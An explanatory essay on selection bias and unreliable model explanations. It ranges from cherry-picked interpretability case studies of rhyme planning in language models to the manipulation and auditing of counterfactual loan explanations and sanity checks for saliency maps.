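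She could use a stricter test, but its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.025% to keep the chance of any false confirmation across 200 cases below 5%. It is usually easier to run a second test on the cases that passed. If the second test also has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the expected number of false confirmations falls from 2 to 0.02. Repeating the same intervention on the same prompt with the same mislabelled features would not help, because it would give the same wrong answer.

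Lindsey and colleagues write that they tried to run their validation experiments only after they had identified a case as interesting. This is good practice, because the results can then contradict the graph that led them to choose the case. But if researchers drop the cases that fail without saying so, the experiment becomes another step in selecting examples.

In follow-up tests on the poem about the carrot, the team found that changing the planning features affected the final word only when they made the change at the line break, which a general disturbance of the model would not explain. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, and Haiku ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. (The criterion may have been a little generous, since one line counted as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare".) Because the sample was random, this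 result is much better evidence about poems in general than another hand-picked couplet would be. However, it measures how often Haiku follows a plan the team inserted, which may differ from how often it makes its own.

### A quarter of the prompts and half of the poems

Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by the limits of their tools. They report getting satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts and finding features for planned words in about half of the poems, which helps readers judge the bias.

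The first figure is how often this team succeeded, by its own judgement, on prompts it had chosen. It is useful because it shows that failures were about three times as common as successes. It doesn't mean that the method explains a quarter of what Haiku does, because the researchers think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved even in the successful cases. Nor does it mean that a quarter of the graphs were correct, since researchers can be satisfied with a wrong graph or reject an accurate one because they can't read it. The success rate would probably be lower on the prompts that people send to Haiku every day, many of which are much longer than a hundred tokens.

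The figure for poems mixes two quantities, how often Haiku plans and how often the tool notices. Let s be the share of the poems in which Haiku planned, and d the share of those plans that the tool detects. If the tool never reports a plan that isn't there, then

s × d = 0.5.

The tool found plans in half of the poems, so Haiku could have planned anywhere from half of them, if the tool detects every plan, to all of them, if it detects only half. This range assumes that every feature counted as a plan actually influenced the poem. Otherwise, the true share could be below half. The share also describes only the poems that the team examined, and may differ for those Haiku writes for other people.

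In their list of limitations, Lindsey and colleagues restrict their claims to specific examples. But in the introduction they write that Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally. That is a claim about how often this happens, which the selected cases don't establish. It may well be true, but a reader who remembers the introduction and forgets the limitations will believe more than the evidence supports.

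### The same poem in other models

Other researchers soon looked for planning in models and poems that the Anthropic team had not chosen. Nainani and colleagues gave nearly the same couplet prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as a plan if it promoted a later word and if suppressing it early removed that word and changed the words leading up to it. No feature passed both tests. The features for "habit" began to matter only when the model was about to write that word, so the model seems to have improvised. On programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, and could switch between the two from one token to the next.

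Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, objected that the evidence from Haiku rested on "a small number of persuasive examples" and on a closed model that outsiders cannot examine. They built a dataset of 1,050 first lines covering ten rhyme sounds and tested 23 open models. For each pair of sounds, they computed the average difference in the model's activations, then added that difference at one position near the end of the first line. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally finished with "where true joy will sing", but when they added the difference that shifts activations towards "-ight", it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

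The researchers also tested whether the words in the middle of a line led up to its rhyme. They hid the first line, deleted the last word of the second line and had each model complete the second line again. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The researchers conclude that planning is universal, even in models with only a billion parameters.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They tested more than ten model sizes from three families. In the larger models, a simple classifier could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a line with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme at a substantial rate, up to 63% of the time. The other models barely used the information at the line break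 and relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Maar and colleagues could intervene at either the line break or the last word, and for each model and pair of rhymes they kept the layer and position that worked best. Changing the activations at the word "wing" is close to changing the word itself, which would also affect a model that picks its rhyme only at the last moment. Their intervention alone therefore doesn't show that a model has a plan. The test in which models finished the lines again is stronger evidence. Ma and Rui focused on the line break, where Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan in Haiku. They plotted the results for every layer, so readers can see that the peak in Gemma-3-27B is part of a broad rise rather than a single lucky value. But their main patching figures rest on only five pairs of prompts,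 and at the best layer the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs.

Haiku may still have planned "rabbit" at the line break, but the couplet does not show how language models in general write rhymes. Most of the open models that Ma and Rui tested did not write them this way.

### Language models that choose the examples

Until recently, people could search only as many graphs as they had the patience to label, and labelling one can take a researcher an hour or two. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to do the labelling. The model describes each feature and sorts the features into groups, for about five cents for a small graph.

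They then used a second model to decide which graphs deserved a person's attention. They started from sentences in Wikipedia, cut off partway through, and kept the places where Gemma-2-2B guessed the next word correctly with a confidence of no more than 80%. They also required that word to be a meaningful one and not, say, "the". Only a few percent of the candidates passed. From these they built 1,000 labelled graphs, and the second model scored each graph from 1 to 10 on five scales:

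- a hidden intermediate concept, or reasoning in several steps
- parallel or competing computations
- abstraction beyond the literal words
- a mechanism that a knowledgeable person would not have expected
- any other interesting structure

The researchers used the scores to pick ten graphs for manual review and presented two of them. In one, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" and the model continued with "Fork". The graph contained features for rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that it was planning ahead. But "fork" here means a branch of a river, so the river features may have helped the model choose "Fork" without any plan for the words after it.

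Patel and colleagues present this as a proof of concept for finding hypotheses, and it is reasonable for that purpose. As evidence about Gemma-2-2B, however, two graphs out of 1,000 are an extremely selected sample. The screening also favours graphs with badly labelled features. The scoring model has access to the labels but not the network, and is instructed to give obvious mechanisms low scores, so a graph can look surprising just because its labels are wrong. If only 1% of the graphs contained a mistake that looked like an unexpected mechanism, those ten graphs could fill the whole shortlist.

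The instructions also illustrate four of the five scales with earlier discoveries, including the Texas step in the Dallas prompt. A judge given these instructions will probably be best at finding more examples of what people have already found. If many teams used similar instructions, much of the literature could end up describing hidden intermediate steps, and readers might mistake an effect of the selection for a fact about language models. The catch-all scale may help a little. It would help more to have people review ten randomly chosen graphs alongside the top ten, without knowing which were which.

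The same labelling system can also show how often an intermediate step appears. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about American states and half about countries, and checked whether each graph contained a group of features for the intermediate state or country. Labelling all 100 graphs cost about five dollars. The system found such a group in 97 graphs. It missed the relevant features in two others, and the last graph had none. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer. The results support a claim about how often this step occurs in one model on one form of question, because the researchers defined the set of questions and accounted for every failure.

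### Choosing cases on purpose

Political scientists have argued about these problems for decades, because they often study a handful of countries in depth and want to draw conclusions about many. In 1990 Barbara Geddes published a well-known critique of choosing cases by their outcome. One of her examples was the theory that repressing trade unions helps poor countries grow. Scholars had studied countries that grew fast, such as Taiwan and South Korea, and found that their governments had kept labour weak. When Geddes looked at a wider range of developing countries, the relationship largely disappeared, because many governments had repressed labour without achieving fast growth.

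A researcher might study only poems in which she found a model planning, notice that they all have simple rhymes, and conclude that simple rhymes make the model plan. To test this, she would also have to look at poems without planning, which may have equally simple rhymes.

Choosing at random, the obvious remedy, works badly for very small samples, as Seawright and Gerring (2008) show in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*. They simulated a population with values between 0 and 1 and an average of 0.5, then drew 500 random samples of 1,000 cases and another 500 of five cases. The sample means averaged about 0.5 at both sizes, but their standard deviation was about 0.009 for the large samples and about 0.128 for the small ones. A researcher who can study only five cases may therefore draw a quite unrepresentative set by chance.

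Seawright and Gerring recommend choosing cases for a stated purpose and describe seven ways to do it. Gerring elsewhere lists nine, including the crucial case, in which a theory is especially likely or unlikely to hold. The table lists six of these types, with examples from work on explaining models.

| Kind of case | Why choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typical: fits a known pattern | To study the mechanism behind the pattern | One of the 97 capitals questions with the expected middle step |
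| Extreme: has an unusually high or low value | To explore what might cause it | The loan applicant with the lowest score |
| Deviant: breaks a known pattern | To find a new explanation | The capitals question whose graph had no middle step |
| Influential: strongly affects the overall result | To check whether the result depends on an error or oddity | A pair of rhymes that accounts for much of an average effect |
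| Crucial: a theory should hold here if anywhere, or is least likely to | To test the theory where the result will be most informative | A simple couplet, for the theory that every model plans its rhymes |
| Most similar: a pair alike except in one respect | To isolate the effect of the difference | The Dallas and Oakland prompts |

Choosing an example non-randomly is justified when the conclusion doesn't depend on how common the case is. Researchers looking for a hypothesis can take whatever case seems most promising, because they will test the hypothesis elsewhere. One counterexample refutes a universal claim no matter how it was found, and safety auditors have good reason to look for the worst behaviour they can provoke. In all three uses, someone still has to confirm that the chosen case is real. A claim about a proportion or an average needs a representative sample, and a hand-picked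 case can't replace one, however detailed the study of it is.

Random selection may also work better than Seawright and Gerring suggest. *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* uses simulations to compare nine methods for studies that aim to estimate causal effects. Simple random sampling, choosing influential cases, and choosing diverse cases that cover the range of variation generally did better than most of the other methods. People who explain single predictions can also often study far more than five cases, since running another prompt takes much less work than studying another country.

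Most of these labels make sense only once the researcher has specified a population. The Dallas prompt, for example, is typical of questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, but probably not of what people ask Haiku. Seawright and Gerring note that their methods cannot be used when little or nothing is known about the population, which is common in research on language models.

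## Choosing among several valid explanations of one decision

Even a fairly selected case can have several valid explanations. The bank that gave its applicant a score of 36 could truthfully tell her that 7,000 less debt would have got her the loan, or that 14,000 more income would have. If the bank chooses after seeing both explanations, it can pick the one that suits it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warned that explanations which highlight a few features give decision makers unchecked power.

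### Why methods disagree

Two methods can give the same feature different scores because they measure different things. Suppose a bank's score equals the applicant's income in thousands, and the bank also records where each applicant lives. Half of all applicants live in the north and earn 30, and half live in the south and earn 50. An applicant from the north scores 30, which is 10 below average.

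Shapley values are a popular way to divide such a difference among the features. Computing them means revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that each feature makes. One version fills in unknown features with values from random applicants. Income then gets −10 and the district gets 0, since the formula doesn't use the district. Another version uses the expected score given the features revealed so far. Knowing that she lives in the north is enough to predict a score of 30, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole −10, and on average each gets −5. Both calculations are correct, but someone who suspects discrimination against the north would find support only in the second.

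Sarpong and Commey note that these two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. *GRANITE* (2026) describes two main sources of disagreement, correlated features and differences in how methods divide the credit when features interact. Changing a single method's settings can also change its explanation, as the choice of baseline did for the applicant with a score of 36. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats this as part of the same problem.

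In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six attribution methods to models trained on criminal-justice records, loan applications, news articles and photographs, and measured how often the methods disagreed. For the news articles, they compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words held the same position in both rankings. On the criminal-justice records, which have only seven features, methods agreed more about which five mattered most. But two methods that each picked five of the seven features at random would share 71% of their picks on average, so a high overlap here is only weak evidence that the methods agree.

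On the criminal-justice records, the plain gradient agreed consistently with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed consistently with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. Methods from different pairs mostly disagreed strongly. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure only sensitivity, while the other two methods also account for the feature's size or its distance from a baseline, so a feature can score high on one measure and low on the other even when both methods are correct.

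Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often found that explanations of the same prediction disagreed. In a separate survey, 14 respondents said they met such disagreements in their daily work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, five had no way to decide, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The researchers also showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations. About a third of the reasons participants gave for preferring one were that it matched their intuition. Choosing an explanation because it seems plausible will tend to hide any behaviour of the model that people don't expect.

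Counterfactual methods can also give different explanations of the same decision. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, ran several of them on one rejected application from an Australian credit dataset. One changed only the bank account field, another changed only the field for other investments, and a third changed all fourteen fields, including sex. The researchers conclude that a provider can get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. In this example, that is true mainly because one algorithm changed every field, and an explanation with fourteen changes would be little use to an applicant. A provider could leave a feature out much more easily, since most of the other algorithms changed only a few fields.

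### A definition of cherry-picking

An accusation of cherry-picking needs a standard to measure the choice against. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, proposed one in January 2026. It starts with the models and explanation methods that the procedure allows. Together they generate a set of admissible explanations for the input x:

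E(x) = {A(f, x) : f ∈ F, A ∈ M},

where F is the set of models and M the set of methods. A utility function u(x, e) then scores each explanation e by some standard of quality, such as how few features it changes. Sorting the explanations by utility, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, gives each one a rank. An explanation is cherry-picked if its rank is greater than 1, meaning that the provider reported anything but the top one.

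In one worked example, a model rejects a loan application from a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. Each row of the table describes an altered application that the model would have accepted.

| Explanation | Income (€) | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Rank by features changed | Distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
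| 2 | 30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| 3 | 26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| 4 | 35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| 5 | 30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

If the bank prefers explanations that change the fewest features, Explanation 1 ranks first. The applicant would then learn that a man earning €3,000 more would have got the loan, which might well lead to a complaint about discrimination. If the bank had stated this preference but reported Explanation 3, it would be cherry-picking.

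The bank can avoid the charge by changing its standard after seeing the table. Suppose it now claims to prefer the explanation closest to the original application. To measure distance, it rescales income and age so that each runs from 0 to 1 over the values in the example, counts a change of gender or job as 1, and takes the square root of the summed squares. Explanation 1 is then at a distance of √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044, while Explanation 3, which doesn't mention gender, is closer at √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025.

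This does not look suspicious from outside. Distance is a common standard, and the bank could say it chose distance because counting features leaves three explanations tied. Hinns and colleagues use the term omittance for this tactic, in which the provider withholds part of its actual procedure and discloses something that sounds reasonable.

The ranking by distance also depends on explanations that nobody would report. Age ranges from 30 to 35 in this example only because Explanations 2 and 5 include an age of 35. Without those two, it would range from 30 to 32, and one extra year would count as 0.5 instead of 0.2. Explanation 3's distance would then increase to 1.122, and the gender change would rank first again. A bank could therefore influence which explanation ranks first by choosing which lower-ranked ones to generate.

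### Is an arbitrary but honest choice cherry-picking?

Suppose Explanation 1 did not exist and the bank's standard was to change the fewest features. Explanations 2, 3 and 4 would tie. Suppose also that the bank's tie-breaking rule puts Explanation 2 first, but a clerk reports Explanation 3 because it is at the top of her screen. She has cherry-picked according to the definition, although she had no motive and Explanation 3 meets the bank's standard as well as Explanation 2 does. Hinns and colleagues accept that any tie-breaking rule is arbitrary and say that ties alone don't imply cherry-picking. But their definition needs such a rule and counts every departure from it as cherry-picking.

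Randomised methods create a similar problem. They start from a number called a seed, and different seeds can lead to different explanations. The definition treats each seed as a separate method. If the bank's procedure names one seed, and the clerk runs it once and reports the result, hers is the only admissible explanation and must rank first. If the procedure allows any seed, another seed would probably have found a better explanation, so the definition counts reporting the same run as cherry-picking, even though she never saw an alternative.

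Goethals and colleagues, by contrast, are concerned only with providers who knowingly choose an explanation for their own benefit, and they exclude choices that fail the user by accident. This is closer to what people normally mean by cherry-picking, and by that standard the clerk did not cherry-pick. However, an auditor can check whether someone followed a rule much more easily than she can find out why they broke it. It seems best to treat a rank above 1 as a broken rule that needs explaining, and to call a choice cherry-picking only if it depended on what the explanation revealed.

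Many cases together can show whether a clerk chose explanations to avoid mentioning gender. If half of the tied explanations in each case mention gender, a clerk who picks at random has about a one-in-a-thousand chance (½¹⁰) of avoiding it ten times in a row, while a clerk who is hiding the role of gender will avoid it every time.

The definition can also be too lenient, because it assumes that the procedure is sound and that nobody designed it with the outcome in mind. If a bank had a written rule to rank every explanation that mentions gender last, following that rule would not be cherry-picking under this definition.

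### Audits on the Adult data

Hinns and colleagues then tested how easily an auditor could catch a dishonest provider. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on Adult, a dataset of American census records often used to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They ran DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, with ten seeds, so each person had ten candidate explanations. The imaginary provider secretly avoided any candidate that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

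When the provider claimed to report the closest candidate, the auditor could show that the claim was false by rerunning the procedure on ten people, because some of the reported explanations were not the closest. The same ten cases did not contradict a claim to report the candidate with the fewest changes, since each reported explanation changed as few features as the best candidate did. Among the first 100 people, however, eight had a reported explanation that changed more features than necessary.

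If the true rate of such cases is 8%, an audit of ten random cases will find none of them about 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰). An auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding one would show only that the provider broke its own rule, not that it was hiding the role of sex. To show that it was hiding this, she could count how often, when candidate explanations tied, the provider passed over one that changed sex for one that didn't.

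An auditor who cannot rerun the procedure cannot assume that cherry-picked explanations will look worse than others. Hinns and colleagues tested this by varying the seed of the model 50 times and the seed of the counterfactual search 50 times. They ran each version twice on the same 500 people, once with all features open to change and once with the sensitive features off limits. In 25 of the resulting 100 pairs of runs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one.

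Excluding some features sometimes helps DiCE find a short explanation sooner, because it can keep the search from trying changes that achieve little. The version used in the study replaces one randomly chosen feature with a value from another person's record, then tries two features, then three, and stops as soon as the prediction flips. It doesn't check whether a smaller change would have worked.

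In the other 75 pairs the restricted search did no better, so the number of changes carries some information about whether a provider restricted the search. But a real auditor sees only one run, not a matched pair, and changing the seed often shifted the average by more than the restriction did. These experiments used one dataset and one kind of model. DiCE's random search is also unusually noisy, and cheating would be easier to spot with a method that always found the smallest change.

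### What an auditor can see

With full access, the auditor has the provider's stated models, methods, seeds, utility function and tie-breaking rule, so she can rebuild the set of explanations and check that the reported one ranks first. She still cannot tell whether the provider tried other procedures and did not report them.

With partial access, she lacks something, such as the model itself or the seed. If she doesn't know the seed, she has to consider every seed the provider might have used. One better explanation from an admissible run is enough to show that the reported one was not the best available, though the provider may never have seen the better one. To clear the provider, she would have to check every admissible run, which is rarely practical.

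An auditor is in the weakest position when she has only the explanations, as she might if rejected applicants pooled their letters or a journalist collected them. Hinns and colleagues prove that she cannot detect cherry-picking in this case if the models, methods and utility function are unrestricted. For any explanation e, some model and method together produce it, so the admissible set E(x) contains every possible explanation. To show that e was the right one to report, the auditor would have to rule out a better one among all of these. She also cannot show that e was the wrong one, because some utility function ranks it first.

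The proof assumes there are no restrictions, but any definite claim a provider makes about its model limits this freedom. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear score, in which increasing a given feature always moves the score in the same direction. Some of its letters tell men that they would have got a loan with a higher income, and others tell women that they would have got one with a lower income. No linear score of income and gender can produce both kinds of letter, so the bank has misdescribed either its model or its method. Hinns and colleagues prove a general version of this result for model families of limited complexity.

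### Fairwashing and choosing the model

Fairwashing means giving people the false impression that an unfair model is fair. Providers can do it by choosing among counterfactuals, but researchers have mostly studied another technique, in which the provider explains a complicated model with a simple one that imitates it. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced a method that generates many simple imitations, all fairer than the original by a chosen measure, so a dishonest company could choose among them. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such an imitation can also justify unfair decisions about people whose data was not used to build it, which makes the deception harder to detect. An imitation that looks fairer than the original must differ from it somewhere, whereas the explanations in the loan table are all true of the model.

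A company that hasn't yet settled on a model has even more freedom to choose an explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models that made identical predictions across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type agreed much more on the rankings than models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models. Each explanation may be correct for its own model, since two models can give the same yes-or-no answer for different reasons. But a rejected loan applicant might have received a quite different explanation if the bank had used the other model.

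Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, showed how someone could exploit this. They started with a standard model for each of 23 datasets and noted its most important feature. Then they ran an automated search for an hour on each dataset, looking for more accurate models in which that feature was no longer among the top three. For about a third of the datasets they found none. For another third, the feature had dropped out of the top three in almost every more accurate model, so a person could get the wanted explanation without aiming for it. A search that aimed for the explanation directly found a suitable model within six minutes for 14 of the datasets. Manipulation was easiest when several features carried the same information, because a model can then rely on one in place of another. They present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice.

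### The right to an explanation in EU law

The choice of explanation can have legal consequences. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) concerns a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company refused her relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result, it sent her a score and said it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the referring Austrian court, this information suggested that her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had treated her as not creditworthy.

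The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

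An explanation that doesn't match the real assessment clearly fails this test. The judgment is less clear about a bank that selects among true explanations, because the court did not say which counterfactual a company must give when there are several. It did say that the person must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. If gender affected the decision in the loan table, Explanation 3 alone would not show this, and a court could reasonably find it inadequate. But the bank could reply that it had truthfully told her how different data would have changed the result.

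### Fixing the procedure in advance

Because cherry-picking is so hard to detect afterwards, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the provider's freedom beforehand. Providers should disclose the whole procedure, including every setting, the seeds and the amount of computation, measured in steps rather than minutes because a faster computer completes more steps in the same time. If a method is random, a policy should fix the seeds in advance or require results from several of them. Hinns and colleagues also want whole industries, such as banking, to agree on standard methods and utility functions, so that a bank can't choose whichever ones suit it.

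Other proposals would make the choice matter less. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) suggested that several varied counterfactuals may be more helpful than only the closest one. If the bank had to send the applicant in the loan table its top two explanations, she would learn about the role of gender under either standard. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer with the data could train many plausible models and plot a given feature's importance in each. If the reported value lies far from the rest, someone may have searched for it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would leave fewer explanations to choose from, but the methods could all agree on a wrong one.

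Disclosure cannot prove that the provider considered no other explanations. An auditor can rerun the disclosed procedure and confirm that it produces the reported explanation, but the provider might still have tried fifty seeds and disclosed the one it liked. Declaring the procedure before the first application arrives prevents this for new applicants, but a bank could test several procedures on last year's applicants and declare the one whose explanations rarely mention gender. Preregistration has the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues note that it helps only if the plan covers the whole range of models and settings that an automated search could try.

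An explanation chosen honestly can also hide the role of gender, because counterfactual methods usually leave out features that people cannot change. Goethals and colleagues point out that DiCE lets its user list the features an explanation may include, and that its counterfactuals will never reveal discrimination if sensitive features are not on the list. The explanation that best helps one applicant get a loan may therefore be useless to another who suspects that the bank treated her unfairly.

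A regulator can test directly whether a model uses gender, rather than looking for it in explanations. She can change only the gender field on every application and count how many decisions flip. She should also record the change in each score, because changing gender alone may not flip the decision for some applicants, possibly including the woman in the loan table. This test requires access to the model, and it won't detect discrimination through something correlated with gender, such as a history of part-time work.

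## Convincing explanations of models that have learned nothing

An explanation can be chosen by a fair rule and still describe nothing that the model learned. Suppose a heatmap of a bird photograph highlights the bird's outline. We should ask whether the same method would also highlight the outline for a network that cannot recognise birds. If it would, the heatmap is evidence about the photograph and the method, but not about what the network learned.

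The earlier calculation of what a chosen example is worth assumed a value of 5% for q, the chance that a case looks convincing when the method doesn't work. Researchers can estimate q by running the method on systems that they know lack the mechanism, and for some popular methods it is far higher than 5%.

### Heatmaps of randomised networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of this kind for heatmap methods. The first replaces a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until nothing learned is left. A new heatmap is made at each stage. If a method shows what the network learned, its heatmap should change a great deal.

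In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network's predictions on new images are no better than chance. They compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If an explanation stayed the same after the diagnoses were randomised, it could not have been explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

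| Method | How it makes a heatmap | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much each pixel affects the output | Large change |
| GradCAM | Uses the gradient to weight the activity of the last convolutional layer | Large change |
| Guided Backprop | Computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Almost none |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backprop | Almost none |
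| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients and multiplies by the pixel's distance from a baseline | Signs change, shapes remain |

With Integrated Gradients, a viewer could still make out a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. With a black baseline, the method multiplies the gradient by the image itself, so the bird shows through even if the gradient is random. The sign of each score indicates whether a pixel counts for or against the label, and the signs lost their correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Many heatmaps show only the size of each score, so their viewers would miss this change. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also notes that some numerical measures registered a change where the pictures looked very similar.

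Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in an image. The detector uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembles the heatmaps from Guided Backprop. In a photograph of a bird, most of the edges belong to the bird, so the output can pass for an explanation to a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird.

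A very simple network shows how a heatmap can trace edges. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby filter results are positive. The pattern of positive results is the same across a plain patch of sky, so the gradient is constant there, but both change at the edge of a wing. The heatmap therefore outlines the wing even if the filter's nine numbers are random.

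### Criticisms of the randomisation tests

A heatmap might look the same for a trained network and a random one because it is correct for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may well do so too, since there is nothing else to respond to.

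They therefore designed tasks in which the trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, they paired a photograph from one group of categories, such as espresso, with a photograph from another, such as baboon, and trained a network to name only the item from the first group. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. In another, they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and the Guided Backprop heatmaps for the trained and untrained networks again differed clearly.

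These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backprop always ignores what a network has learned. They give less reason to trust a single heatmap of a single centred object, because a viewer still can't tell from it whether the network was trained. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method for explaining a model must depend on the model, but they worry that so many methods will pass a carefully designed test that the test can't help anyone choose between them.

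Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to randomising only the upper layers. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful heatmap will leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer may barely alter the output. These are good reasons not to demand a completely different heatmap at every stage, but they don't explain why Guided Backprop's heatmaps hardly changed even when Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer.

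Binder and colleagues also show that pure noise does very well on the test. A common measure of similarity between two heatmaps A and B, called SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps in a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the heatmaps count as very different. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would get an almost perfect score. Running it twice on the same network would expose it, but the general problem remains: noisier methods get better scores whether or not they are more faithful.

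The randomisation test can conflict with other tests. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of each image and measured the effect on the prediction, Guided Backprop identified the important regions better than the gradient or Integrated Gradients did. This may be partly because blurring a bird's outline makes the bird harder for almost any network to recognise. If so, an edge detector might do well too. The comparison would be more informative if it included one.

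Binder and colleagues conclude that nobody should rank explanation methods by this randomization test alone. A method that passes may still be wrong. The test is more useful as a warning about methods that fail it. If a method gives the same heatmap for the trained network and a fully random one, that heatmap is not evidence of what the trained network learned, however sensible it looks.

### The dead salmon

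A similar problem appeared in neuroscience when Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned the brain of a dead salmon for *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and, as Murphy (2009) recounts in *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. A standard analysis found a few places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to rise when the photographs were shown.

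The scanner divides a brain into small cubes called voxels, and a typical scan has about 130,000. Testing each one separately makes false positives almost certain. At a threshold of one in a thousand, researchers should expect about 130 from a brain in which nothing is happening. The simplest correction for multiple comparisons divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a 5% threshold becomes about 0.0000004.

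Researchers knew about such corrections but often left them out. According to Murphy, some thought the corrections were too strict and would hide real activity. Bennett suggested reporting results both with and without correction. The salmon made the problem with omitting corrections obvious, because everyone knew there was no activity to find.

### Sentiment in an untrained language model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper since revised, describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model from Google. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing about language. They ran it on 300 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative and looked for signs of sentiment in its activity.

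The researchers first averaged the activity in each layer over the words of a sentence, extracted its main directions of variation, and checked whether each direction correlated with the labels. Many correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, but with so many tests, some were bound to pass by chance. As in the salmon study, the researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they say they don't expect these correlations to remain significant after a correction.

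They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from a layer's activity. Its accuracy on sentences it had not seen was better than one would expect from a network that has learned nothing. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not fix this kind of result, because a random network's activity does carry information about sentiment. The network gives each word an arbitrary starting pattern of activity, but the pattern is the same every time the word appears. The activity for sentences containing "dreadful" therefore differs systematically from the activity for sentences containing "delightful", and the probe can learn from the labels which differences predict sentiment. It would be a mistake to conclude that BERT had learned about sentiment, because all the learning happened in the probe.
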